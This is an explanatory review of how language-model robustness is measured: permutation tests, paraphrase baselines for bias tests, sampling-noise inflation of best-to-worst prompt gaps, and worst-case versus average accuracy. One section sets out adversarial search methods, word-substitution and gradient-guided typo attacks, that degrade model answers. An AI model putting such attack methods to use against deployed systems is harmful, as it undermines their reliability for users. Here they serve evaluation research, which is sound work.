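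The method computes a p-value by shuffling the responses between the two prompts and recomputing everything. It shuffles responses rather than similarity scores because scores that share a response are not independent. It needs no answer key or access to the model's probabilities, so it also works on closed models.

Rauba and colleagues tried it by putting instructions such as "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question. They expected four medical roles to leave the responses unchanged and four others, including a comedian and a child, to change them. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the medical roles had a significant effect, but five of the eight tests of other roles showed one. They conclude that smaller models showed no such pattern and are less robust, which is true of Gemma-2-9B but not of Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma's responses changed significantly for three medical roles and none of the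 others. Llama's changed significantly for three of the other roles and no medical ones, which fits the expected pattern at least as well as GPT-4's results.

The results also depend on the embedding model. In Rauba and colleagues' comparison of embeddings, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect with the model used for most experiments, but all four did with each of three alternatives. Those effects were small, at 0.02 to 0.09, compared with 0.35 to 0.48 for the child. A non-significant result from this method may therefore mean only that the chosen embedding model does not capture the difference.

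In another experiment, they changed patient details that should affect advice on heart disease, such as cholesterol, and details that should not, such as the patient's name. A model that never changes its advice would pass a test that used only the irrelevant details. The best model was Phi-3 when they allowed a false alarm rate of 1% and Mistral-7B when they allowed 5%.

### Paraphrases as a control

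A perturbation can change a model's output more than rerunning the same input does, for reasons unrelated to what the perturbation was meant to test. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that this undermines many tests of bias in language models. These tests typically change one attribute of a person, such as gender, and attribute any change in the output to that attribute. But replacing "he" with "she" also changes the tokens and their statistical associations, and a model may react to those changes as it would to any edit. Yang and colleagues therefore measure a paraphrase baseline, the change in output caused by harmless rewording, and test whether the targeted edit changes the output more.

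They demonstrated the problem on 919 medical exam questions that each describe a patient, excluding questions in which gender was clinically relevant. They tested two versions of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In one condition they swapped the patient's gender, and in the other GPT-5.2 paraphrased one randomly chosen sentence.

| Model | Flips after gender swap | Flips after paraphrase | p-value, flip rate | p-value, JSD |
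|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 | 0.285 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 | 0.016 |

Yang and colleagues feature the smaller model's result in their summary. Changing gender produced a flip rate of 14.9%, but paraphrasing one sentence had almost the same effect, so the rate alone doesn't establish gender bias. The larger model reacted more to gender than to paraphrase, but only by 1.4 points.

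The comparison is fair only if the paraphrase changes about as much text as the targeted edit. As Yang and colleagues raised the share of paraphrased tokens in patient descriptions from 5% to 60%, Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on one question and from 5% to 13% on another. They therefore tried to make each paraphrase change the same share of tokens as the corresponding edit, to within half a percentage point. GPT-5.2 had up to 50 attempts at each paraphrase. If none matched, they used the closest attempt that did not exceed the target share.

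Yang and colleagues then re-examined MedPerturb, a 2025 study by Gourabathina and colleagues, which had reported that changes of gender and style influenced language models more than clinicians. The data consist of 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient can manage at home, whether they need a visit, and whether they need resources such as laboratory tests. The four perturbations swapped the patient's gender, removed all signs of gender, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or added expressive language such as exclamations. Yang and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 models with five measures of change, which makes 120 tests across the questions and perturbations. They applied the Bonferroni correction within groups of twelve.

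Only 5 of the 120 tests were significant. All five involved expressive language on the smaller model. They cover only two of the three questions, because several measures detected the same effects. With 120 tests at the corrected threshold, chance would produce about 0.5 significant results on average, so the effect of expressive language is probably real. On the question about managing at home, the flip rate for expressive language was 17 points higher than for the paraphrases. No test of gender was significant on either model.

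They also used a permutation test to compare the perturbations with reruns, sampling ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.7. The table shows how many of the three questions each perturbation had a significant effect on.

| Perturbation | Model | Compared with reruns | Compared with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 8B | 0 | 0 |
| Gender swapped | 70B | 2 | 0 |
| Gender removed | 8B | 0 | 0 |
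| Gender removed | 70B | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain phrases | 8B | 3 | 0 |
| Uncertain phrases | 70B | 3 | 0 |
| Expressive language | 8B | 3 | 2 |
| Expressive language | 70B | 3 | 0 |

Fourteen effects exceeded the variation between reruns, but twelve of those did not significantly exceed the effect of paraphrasing. Part of that reduction comes from differences between the tests rather than from the stricter control. The rerun test checks whether two sets of sampled answers differ at all, while the paraphrase test checks whether one change is larger than another on average and uses different measures. Yang and colleagues acknowledge these differences but do not estimate how much each contributes.

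They also checked that the method could detect known effects. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?", the flip rate was 87% for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far above the paraphrase baseline. As expected, adding one year to the patient's age had almost no effect on the answer.

A test of occupational stereotypes found a real gender bias. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for the person's profession. They measured the log-odds of "professor", the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "nurse", and fitted a regression:

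change in log-odds = β × direction of swap + error

The direction is +1 when the edited biography describes a woman and −1 when it describes a man. For both models β was about −0.5, so describing a person as a woman multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6. The evidence for this shift was very strong, but the shift rarely changed an answer because the models usually favored one answer strongly. On 4,472 biographies, swapping gender raised the larger model's flip rate by only 0.7 points over paraphrasing. On a smaller set of 1,724, the smaller model's excess flip rate was not significant (p = 0.093), but the effect measured by JSD was (p = 0.00002).

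Measuring direction adds information because harmless paraphrases should not consistently favour one profession. Yang and colleagues also re-analysed DiscrimEval, a set of scenarios in which a model makes yes-or-no decisions about people. They compared 14 demographic profiles with a white, 60-year-old man across 70 scenarios. On the larger Llama model, changing the race to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, but no profile had a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing. All the measures in that test ignore direction, so paraphrases that raise the odds in some scenarios and lower them in others could have the same JSD as a profile that raises them nearly everywhere. The result shows that the effects of the demographic changes were not unusually large, but it doesn't rule out a consistent bias.

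### Whether paraphrase is a fair control

The main objection to using paraphrases as a baseline is that a paraphrase may change the meaning. One patient in the MedPerturb data describes a "somewhat intense ache" in the arms after sneezing. Swapping the gender changed one token, so the matched paraphrase also changed one token, from "somewhat" to "fairly". A clinician could reasonably read that as slightly more severe pain. Paraphrases that change the meaning raise the baseline and can hide a real effect of gender.

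Yang and colleagues accept this point and reply that it makes their test conservative. They say a non-significant result means only that the test couldn't distinguish an effect from the reference, not that the effect is absent. With 100 patient descriptions, the test could miss even a moderate effect. They treat paraphrase as one possible control, somewhat like a placebo in a drug trial. Their main claim is that researchers need some reference for how much a model reacts to harmless edits.

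The choice of control can change the conclusion. Yang and colleagues also used an alternative control, which added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." to the original description. Compared with this control, uncertain and expressive language both had many significant effects, including on the larger model. The researchers attribute much of this to length, since the style changes altered far more tokens than the extra sentence did. Gender had no significant effect under either control, so that finding is more secure than the findings about style.

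Matching the amount of edited text was also difficult for the style changes, which typically replaced more than half of the tokens. Of the 196 paraphrases that had to change more than 20% of the text, 153 fell short of their target, and almost all of these were controls for uncertain or expressive language. Expressive language, the only perturbation with a significant effect, therefore had one of the weakest controls. Yang and colleagues doubt that this explains the effect, because half of the paraphrases for expressive language reached at least 97% of their target.

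A paraphrase baseline also cannot show that a flip is harmless. If changing a patient's gender changes the diagnosis, the patient may receive the wrong treatment, whether or not a paraphrase would have changed it too. The baseline only helps identify the cause of the flip, and therefore the remedy. Training a model to ignore gender would do little to reduce a general sensitivity to wording.

### Separating wording from sampling

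The paraphrase baselines above each used one paraphrase per edit, so they can't show how much results vary between paraphrases. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) sample several answers to each of several paraphrases of a question. They split the total variance of the answers into the average variance within each paraphrase, which is sampling noise, and the variance between the paraphrases' averages, which reflects the wording.

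Suppose a tester collects ten answers to each of three paraphrases, and the model gets 9, 9 and 3 right. The overall accuracy is 0.7, and the variance of a right-or-wrong score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variances within the paraphrases are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.21, which average 0.13. The remaining 0.08 is the variance between the paraphrases' averages of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Wording therefore accounts for 0.08/0.21, or 38%, of the variance. Cox and colleagues call this share the prompt sensitivity ratio. For free text they compute it from embeddings of the answers. (Romanou and colleagues use a related split of variance in *Brittlebench*.)

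Even a model unaffected by wording has a ratio above zero, because averages of a few random answers differ by chance. Cox and colleagues estimate the ratio expected from sampling noise alone as 1 divided by the number of answers per paraphrase. In the example that is 10%, so 38% suggests a real effect of wording. With two answers per paraphrase it would be 50%, and a ratio of 38% would not be evidence of such an effect.

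They tested the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 trivia questions, with 12 answers to each question. The table shows the ratio for different ways of dividing those answers among paraphrases.

| Paraphrases × answers each | Expected from noise alone | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 16.7% | 34.0% | 38.0% |
| 3 × 4 | 25.0% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| 4 × 3 | 33.3% | 44.2% | 46.3% |
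| 6 × 2 | 50.0% | 52.8% | 53.5% |

The chat model has the higher ratio in every row and on a second set of questions. Cox and colleagues conclude that training after the base stage makes models more sensitive to wording. But their formula may exaggerate the difference. To avoid dividing by zero, they add 0.0001 to the wording variance and 0.0002 to the total, so a question that gets the same answer all 12 times has a ratio of 50%. This raises the average above the noise level in every row except the last. It would affect the chat model more if that model gives identical answers more often, which is plausible because earlier work found that training after the base stage narrows the range of a model's answers. In the last row, where a question with identical answers has the same ratio as pure noise, the gap between the two models is only 0.7 points (1.2 on the second set).

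The design can also help detect wrong answers, because answers to a question are more likely to be wrong when they vary more. Cox and colleagues measured how well this variation separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For GPT-3.5 on the trivia questions, the score was 79.0 with six answers to one paraphrase and 84.9 with one answer to each of six paraphrases. For the same number of answers, a new wording was therefore more informative than another run of the same one. Extra paraphrases hardly improved the score for the Llama 2 base model.

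## Average, worst-case and adversarial robustness

A tester can score a model's answers to several wordings of each question in more than one way. In this invented test, a model answers five questions in three wordings each.

| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 3 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 4 | Right | Right | Wrong |
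| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Average accuracy is the share of correct answers across natural variants, which are wordings that real users might send. In this example it is 60%. Worst-case accuracy is accuracy under the least favourable perturbation in a stated set. If the tester must use one wording throughout, it is also 60%, because the model scores the same on all three wordings. If the tester can pick the worst wording for each question, it falls to 20%, because the model answers only question 1 correctly in all three wordings. To measure adversarial accuracy, a program searches for an edit that makes the model fail, rather than choosing from a fixed set of wordings, so the score depends on how hard the program searches.

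*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) uses best-case scoring to test whether a model has learned a fact in any form. It paraphrases the answer options of multiple-choice questions and scores each option, right or wrong, by its most probable phrasing, so the right option has no unfair advantage. Averaging over the phrasings would test robustness instead.

Average accuracy often changes little when questions are reworded. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), seven of eight models scored 0.9 to 4.4 points lower on paraphrases than on the original questions, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.2 points higher. Each model answered only 132 to 146 questions, so the largest drop amounts to about six questions.

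### Why best-to-worst gaps exaggerate

Researchers often measure sensitivity by the gap between a model's best and worst prompts, as FormatSpread does for prompt layouts. Part of any such gap is chance. Suppose a tester has ten equivalent prompts and 200 items, and the model answers every item correctly with probability 0.7, in independent draws, whichever prompt it gets. The score for one prompt has a standard error of:

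√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 points

On average, the lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is 1.54 standard errors below the mean, and the highest is 1.54 above it. With a standard error of 3.24 points, the expected gap is 3.08 × 3.24, or about 10 points. The tester would typically see a best prompt at 75% and a worst at 65%, even though the model is not sensitive to wording. The table gives the expected gap in points for other test sizes.

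| Equivalent prompts | 50 items | 200 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.3 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 29.2 | 14.6 | 6.5 |

Gaps from two studies are hard to compare if one used more prompts or fewer items than the other.

As with Atil and colleagues' ten reruns, the gap is much larger when the tester picks the best and worst results for each question separately. The same model, whose accuracy doesn't depend on wording, would score 2.8% (0.7¹⁰) with the worst of ten wordings for each question and nearly 100% with the best. The share of answers that change at least once also grows with the number of wordings. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), a test of bias in eight models, 10.5% of judgements changed at least once across three wordings and 17.1% across five. Across three identical calls, 6.3% changed, though on a smaller sample, so variation between reruns could account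 for more than half of the 10.5%.

The inflation is smaller if the model always gets most items right or always gets them wrong. When the tester uses the same N items for every prompt, and pᵢ is the chance of a right answer to item i, the standard error is:

√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / N

An item with a probability of 0 or 1 adds nothing to the sum. Suppose the model always answers 60% of the 200 items correctly, always fails 20% and has an even chance of answering each of the rest correctly. Its accuracy is still 70%, but the standard error is 1.6 points and the expected gap is 4.9 points. Chance therefore inflates the gap less for models that answer more consistently. *Same Question, Different Answers* found that two runs of GPT-OSS 20B disagreed about 4% of the time. With ten prompts and 200 items, that much variation would produce a gap of at most about 3 points. For Llama 3 8B, with 45% disagreement,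 chance could produce a gap of up to 10 points.

Inflation also shrinks when one option really is much better or worse than the others. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) simulated two models on 500 tasks. When their true accuracies were 50% and 50.5%, the winner's score exceeded its own true accuracy by 1.26 points on average. When they were 50% and 60%, the average excess was below 0.01 points. Similarly, if nine prompts have a true accuracy of 70% and a tenth has a true accuracy of 50%, the tester will almost always identify the worst prompt and measure its accuracy with little bias, but the best score among the other nine will still be inflated.

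Even at temperature zero, each wording changes the model's answers on a different set of items where its top choices are nearly tied. The prompt that scores worst on one set of 200 items may therefore score about average on the next 200.

The remedy is to choose prompts on one part of the data and score them on another, which *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends for anyone who selects a prompt by its score. A tester can pick the best and worst prompts on 100 of the 200 items and compare them on the other 100. In the example with no sensitivity, the chosen prompts would score about 77% and 63% on the first half, but both would have an expected score of 70% on the second. Repeating the test with the halves swapped and averaging the two gaps uses every item. If real differences exist, this method tends to underestimate the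 largest one, because 100 items may not be enough to identify the worst prompt.

Splitting the items does not work when the tester picks a different wording for each question. The tester then has to use some runs to choose each question's worst wording and score that wording on fresh runs of the same question.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured how much an instruction's apparent advantage is inflated when it is chosen for its high score. A small Qwen model wrote four rewrites of its own instruction, and a program picked the one that scored best on a set of 8 to 256 items. The winner's advantage shrank on held-out items by about as much as a model of pure sampling noise predicted.

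### The worst wording of each request

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, picked the best and worst wordings separately for each request. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of every request in a short version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended user requests, and reviewed and corrected them by hand. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compared each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo and estimated the probability, as a percentage, that the tested model's response was better. A score of 50 therefore means equal quality.

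Llama-2-70B-chat scored 32.2 on the original requests and 29.2 on average over all eleven wordings. It scored 9.4 with the worst wording of each request and 54.9 with the best. The gap between the worst and best scores depends heavily on the number of wordings tested.

| Wordings per request | 1 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst score | 29.2 | 21.0 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| Best score | 29.2 | 37.3 | 47.6 | 54.9 |

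Cao and colleagues chose ten paraphrases because the scores seemed to level off, but the eleventh wording still widened the gap between the best and worst wordings by 1.3 points. The standard deviation between wordings of a request averaged 15.6 points for this model. Eleven random draws from a bell curve with that standard deviation would span about 50 points, slightly more than the observed 45.5. The gap therefore adds little information beyond the standard deviation, some of which may come from sampling noise or from the judge. Cao and colleagues report no error bars and no reruns of a single wording, which would show how much.

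Cao and colleagues also tried to predict which wording would be worst. Neither the model's familiarity with the wording nor its internal values helped much. When Llama-2-70B-chat had to choose between its own best and worst wordings, it picked the better one 59% of the time, and the smaller Llama models did so close to 50% of the time. They conclude that bad prompts are hard to identify in advance. But the worst of the eleven similar wordings would also be unpredictable if their scores differed only by chance.

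The low agreement between models supports this suspicion. The two Gemma models had the same worst wording on 13% of requests, compared with about 9% expected by chance, and all three Llama models had the same one on 2%, compared with about 0.8%. Cao and colleagues call the Gemma models' agreement over the full ranking moderate (Kendall's W of 0.55), but two random rankings have an average W of 0.5. Some wordings are probably worse for several models, but the effect looks small next to the 45-point gap.

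The finding that larger models are no more robust is also uncertain. The spread between wordings was 11.8 points for the smaller Gemma model and 19.1 for the larger, but the smaller one averaged only 15.3 out of 100, so its score had little room to fall.

### Searching for an edit that fails

An adversarial result can be interpreted only if the tester states which edits were allowed, how much the text could change (the budget), how many queries were made to the model and what kind of access the search had. Without a limit on edits, the search could replace the question with a harder one. More queries give it more chances to find a failure. A white-box search has access to the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how strongly each part of the input affects the model's error. A black-box search has access only to the model's outputs, so it has to find effective edits by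 trial and error.

A typical word-level black-box search deletes each word in turn and records how much the error changes. It takes the word that mattered most, tries near-synonyms and discards any that an embedding model rates as too different. It keeps the replacement that increases the error most and moves on to the next word, until the model fails or the budget runs out. A character-level search works the same way with typos instead of synonyms.

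*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted seven such attacks, and *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) built a white-box search for typos. The two studies differ on all of these points.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Gan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text under attack | The task instruction | The question and its options |
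| Permitted edits | Typos, synonyms, irrelevant additions, translated instructions | Wrong neighbouring key, doubled letter, missing letter, extra space |
| Budget | Varies by attack, such as a minimum similarity of 0.8 | 1, 2, 4 or 8 edits |
| Queries | About 100 passes through the test data per prompt | One batch of candidate typos per edit |
| Access | Outputs only | Weights of four small models; larger models received typos found on one of these |

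Zhu and colleagues report relative drops, so a fall from 90% to 45% and a fall from 20% to 10% both count as 50%. The two word-level attacks caused the largest average drops, 31% and 33%, although the paper's summary gives 39% for word-level attacks. Translated instructions caused a 22% drop, and the two typo attacks caused drops of 21% and 17%. The average drop across all attacks was 69% for Vicuna-13B, 51% for Llama 2 13B, 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4.

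Vicuna's accuracy on film reviews averaged 21% before any attack, where guessing would give 50%, so it must often have failed to produce a usable label. The searches started from the three best of ten prompts of each type, and this selection inflated the starting scores and therefore the measured drops in accuracy. GPT-4 received only prompts that the search had found on ChatGPT. Such prompts transferred poorly between the other models, so a direct search on GPT-4 would probably have lowered its accuracy more.

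Some adversarial prompts may also be invalid because the rewording changes their meaning. Five evaluators accepted at least 85% of the 100 prompts they checked, including "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with", in which the search had replaced "question" with "answer". Excluding the prompts they rejected lowered the word-level drops only to 29% and 31%, but these figures may still reflect invalid prompts if the evaluators were too lenient.

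In another test, Zhu and colleagues combined adversarial instructions with questions from AdvGLUE, the filtered set of attacks described earlier. GPT-4's accuracy on film reviews fell from 64% with a clean instruction to 0% when one word-level attack altered the instruction. A model that misread the reviews would still guess some labels correctly, so the altered instruction probably stopped GPT-4 from giving either label in the expected form.

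For each edit, Gan and colleagues used gradients to find the words with the most influence on the model, made random typos in them and kept the typo that most raised the probability of the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one typo lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 43.7% to 38.6%, and eight lowered it to 19.2%. This search targeted wrong answers only indirectly, so one that targeted them directly might lower accuracy further.

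Their most useful control was to place the same kinds of typos at random. The table shows GSM8K accuracy with four typos.

| Model | Original | Random typos | Searched typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43.7 | 39.2 | 27.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 39.9 | 40.3 | 29.8 |
| Vicuna-33B | 38.2 | 37.4 | 26.4 |

Random typos lowered scores by at most 4.5 points, while typos chosen by search lowered them by 10 to 17, so most of the damage came from the choice of typos. The Vicuna result is the strongest evidence for this, because the search ran on Mistral and could not have exploited chance errors in Vicuna's answers. The search may still have found typos that make a question harder for anyone. A reader would surely notice one of the example edits, which turns "Measurable" into "Me aaurable", although Gan and colleagues call the edits imperceptible because the original and edited texts share most of their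 tokens.

The transferred typos also affected closed models. Eight edits lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on 100 GSM8K questions from 72% to 58% and GPT-4's from 88% to 81%. Gan and colleagues attribute GPT-4's smaller drop to human-level comprehension, which goes too far because the search for damaging typos was run against Mistral, not GPT-4.

### Newer models and models that reason

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Some later attacks have a language model rewrite whole questions, which avoids the broken sentences that word substitution often produces. For example, *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) instructs a model to rephrase MMLU questions without changing their meaning.

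The evidence so far does not show that writing out reasoning steps is enough to protect models from corrupted words, though it might give them a chance to notice and correct the errors. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3, which reasons in text, and five models that reason in internal values without writing out the steps. Adversarial questions lowered Qwen3's accuracy from 70.7% to 32.3%. The other five models scored between 24% and 56% on the original questions and below 3% on the adversarial ones.

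The study then swapped the reasoning between the two versions of each question.

| Model | Original question, original reasoning | Original question, adversarial reasoning | Adversarial question, adversarial reasoning | Adversarial question, original reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 70.7 | 35.3 | 32.3 | 70.3 |
| CODI (internal steps) | 56.0 | 33.0 | 2.7 | 25.7 |
| RoT (internal steps) | 24.3 | 23.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

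For Qwen3, restoring the original reasoning removed almost the whole effect, so the attack seems to work by corrupting the written steps. A simpler explanation is that the model copied the answer from the reasoning, which often contains it. A model that did this would score about 70% whatever the question. For RoT, the reasoning made almost no difference, so the attack must have affected the answer in some other way.

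Reasoning can also fail to help when typos are random rather than chosen to cause errors. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added random keyboard errors to questions. GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points with its thinking mode on, 1.6 times its loss with the mode off, although its accuracy on clean questions was nearly the same in both modes. This is a result about average robustness, but the loss is about as large as some of those found by searching for the most damaging typos on models from 2023 and 2024. The studies used different amounts of noise, so their results can't be compared directly.

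Results on conversational pressure are more favourable to reasoning models. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged the answers of nine reasoning models over several turns. Most held to their answers significantly better than instruction-tuned models, although misleading suggestions worked on all nine. A misleading suggestion adds false information, so these results provide little evidence of how models handle rewordings that preserve the meaning.

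### Which measure suits a deployed model

Cao and colleagues argue for evaluating worst-case performance because a user with a single request has no labelled data for comparing prompts and cannot be expected to learn prompt design. In one of their examples, Llama-2-7B-chat was asked whether an email with the subject "Dermatologists don't like her!" was spam. It answered that the email was probably spam under the original wording, but not spam under a paraphrase. A user who sends the paraphrase gets the wrong answer even if the model's average performance across wordings is good.

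One argument for measuring average rather than worst-case accuracy is that users don't search for failures. Each user sends one wording, so the number of wrong answers depends on average accuracy across wordings, weighted by how often people write them. Worst-case accuracy also keeps falling as testers add wordings. If a model answers each wording correctly 97% of the time, independently, it has a 74% chance of getting ten wordings all right and a 5% chance of getting a hundred all right. Users would see a 3% error rate however many wordings were tested.

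For ordinary use, the reply is the stronger argument. Zhu and colleagues present their attacks as simulations of users' typos and word choices, but users don't test a hundred versions of an instruction on a whole dataset and keep the one that fails most. Gan and colleagues' random typos are closer to ordinary mistakes, and they did less than a third of the damage on GSM8K.

Average accuracy can still hide users who get poor results every time. People who write in a regional dialect or leave out accent marks do so in every request, so a wording that is rare overall may be the usual one for them. Testers can catch this by reporting average accuracy for each user group and checking the lowest, with enough items per group to keep chance differences small.

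Adversarial accuracy is the right measure when somebody gains from a failure. A spammer can rewrite a message until a filter accepts it, and a student can do the same with an essay that a model grades. The tester should have the same budget and access as such a person. For a closed model, that usually means seeing only outputs and making a limited number of queries, but anyone can run a white-box search on an open-weight model.

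Developers can train models for higher worst-case accuracy, and a service can also reduce the effect of wording without retraining. Cao and colleagues averaged a model's next-token probabilities over all eleven wordings, so that every wording led to the same response. Llama-2-70B-chat then scored 31.4, slightly above its previous average of 29.2 and far above its worst case of 9.4. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 17.3, down from an average of 24.0. The method also multiplies the computation needed for every request.

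## Changes of sentence structure and word choice

A tester can reword a question by rearranging it (a syntactic perturbation) or by replacing words with synonyms (a lexical perturbation). If one kind lowers models' accuracy much more than the other, the difference might show what the models rely on to process text.

One comparison of 23 models found that replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, almost five times as much as changing the sentence structure did. But the synonym replacements changed far more of each question than the structural edits did, and they probably damaged some questions. A study with smaller edits and human checks found no such gap.

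### Four ways to rearrange a sentence

| Transformation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active to passive | The surgeon removed the spleen. | The spleen was removed by the surgeon. |
| Extraposition | That the spleen stores blood is well known. | It is well known that the spleen stores blood. |
| Wh-movement | The surgeon will remove which organ? | Which organ will the surgeon remove? |
| Dative alternation | The nurse gave the patient insulin. | The nurse gave insulin to the patient. |

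The passive turns the object into the subject and moves the doer into a phrase with "by". Extraposition moves a subject clause to the end of the sentence and puts "it" in its place. Wh-movement brings a question word such as "which" or "what" to the front. The dative alternation switches between English's two ways of naming a recipient. All four also work in reverse.

Each transformation has exceptions, so a program needs rules for when to apply it. "The dog has a bone" has no natural passive, and "The spleen was removed" can't become active unless the program adds a subject, such as "the surgeon", that the original doesn't mention. Moving a phrase can also attach it to the wrong word. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026), which uses "extraposition" in a broader sense, gives an example that changes "The student from the university wrote the essay" to "The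 student wrote the essay from the university". Most readers would take the second sentence to mean that the essay came from the university.

### Synonyms and syntax in 23 models

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, rewrote three benchmarks by changing sentence structure and by changing word choice. They used 15,858 questions from MMLU and 1,000 from SQuAD, where a model must find the answer in a Wikipedia passage. The third benchmark, AMEGA, has 135 open questions about 20 medical cases. A language model scores the answers against 1,337 criteria based on clinical guidelines, with up to 50 points per case.

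For the synonym version, a compressed copy of Llama 3.3 70B replaced words throughout each item. It was instructed to preserve the meaning and keep technical terms. On SQuAD, it also had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged.

For the syntactic version, a parser, a program that labels the grammatical role of each word, first identified the subject, object and other parts of each main clause. Fixed rules then determined which of the four transformations could apply, in either direction, and one was chosen at random if there were several. Llama then made the change, leaving embedded clauses as they were.

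The models ranged from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. They included closed models such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and open-weight ones from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. All ran at temperature zero without worked examples.

| Benchmark and measure | Mean drop, synonyms | Mean drop, syntax | Rank correlation, synonyms | Rank correlation, syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
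| MMLU, accuracy | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD, F1 | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA, points out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

F1 measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, compares the models' rankings before and after the rewrite.

By McNemar's test, 22 of the 23 models had a highly significant drop on MMLU with synonyms (p < 0.001), and 19 had a significant drop with syntactic changes. On AMEGA, only nine models had a significant drop with synonyms and five with syntactic changes. Kostić and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they say that synonyms significantly harm nearly all models on all tasks. A few AMEGA scores rose after syntactic changes, but none significantly.

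### Whether the synonyms kept the questions intact

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface word patterns than on an abstract grasp of grammar. That would follow only if the two rewrites were equally large and equally valid, and it is not clear that they were equal in either respect.

The paper's example is a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who proposed that some motives matter more for survival than others. The synonym version replaced five words in the question and reworded all four options. "Hierarchy of needs", the correct answer, became "Ladder of necessities", and "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". The syntactic version put both sentences of the question into the passive and left the options unchanged.

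The rules also skip sentences that don't meet their conditions, and Kostić and colleagues don't report how many MMLU questions stayed the same. Unchanged questions reduce the average drop. If the rules changed only half of the questions, a mean drop of 1.64 points would mean a drop of about 3.3 points on the changed ones.

Llama also disobeyed its instructions when it chose the synonyms in the example. "Hierarchy of needs" is the name of Maslow's theory, and "expectancy-value" is the name of another theory of motivation, so it should have kept both. A psychology student could probably still choose "Ladder of necessities", but would first have to work out which theories the options referred to, so the item has become harder for people as well as for models. In other items, a synonym may remove the correct answer. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, automatic substitution turned a student's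 correct answer, "The motor will run", into "The alarm will go off", which the grading model rightly marked as wrong.

Kostić and colleagues report no human check of either version, although checking a sample would have been practical. For *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five annotators judged 1,072 pairs of reworded questions from three other benchmarks and agreed with the automatic filter's verdict on 96.9% to 98.0% of the pairs, depending on the benchmark.

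The published scores give a rough upper limit on how many questions the synonyms made unanswerable. Random guessing on MMLU gives 25%. If a tenth of the questions had become unanswerable, and they were a fair sample of the test, every model would lose at least a tenth of its accuracy above 25%. Among models that scored clearly above chance, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the smallest such loss, at 15% (8.8 of 59.9 points), so under the same assumption at most about 15% of the questions became unanswerable. Qwen3-4B lost 24%, so it must also have failed on questions that other models could still answer. Unanswerable questions could therefore explain most of the loss in the best models, but not all of it in the weaker ones.

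Results on SQuAD give some support to the idea that rewritten answer options caused much of the loss on MMLU. The correct answers on SQuAD were protected from rewriting, and replacing words with synonyms did only slightly more harm than changing the syntax. Averages over the 23 models show that the size of this difference also depends on the measure.

| SQuAD measure | Mean drop, synonyms | Mean drop, syntax |
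|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the correct answer | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| F1 (word overlap) | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Semantic similarity | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The last measure gives partial credit for a correct answer in different words, and by that measure the two rewrites lowered scores by almost the same amount. Some of the extra drop in exact match probably came from models that found the right answer but worded it differently or copied too much or too little of the passage. SQuAD also supplies a passage, unlike MMLU, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of MMLU's answer options.

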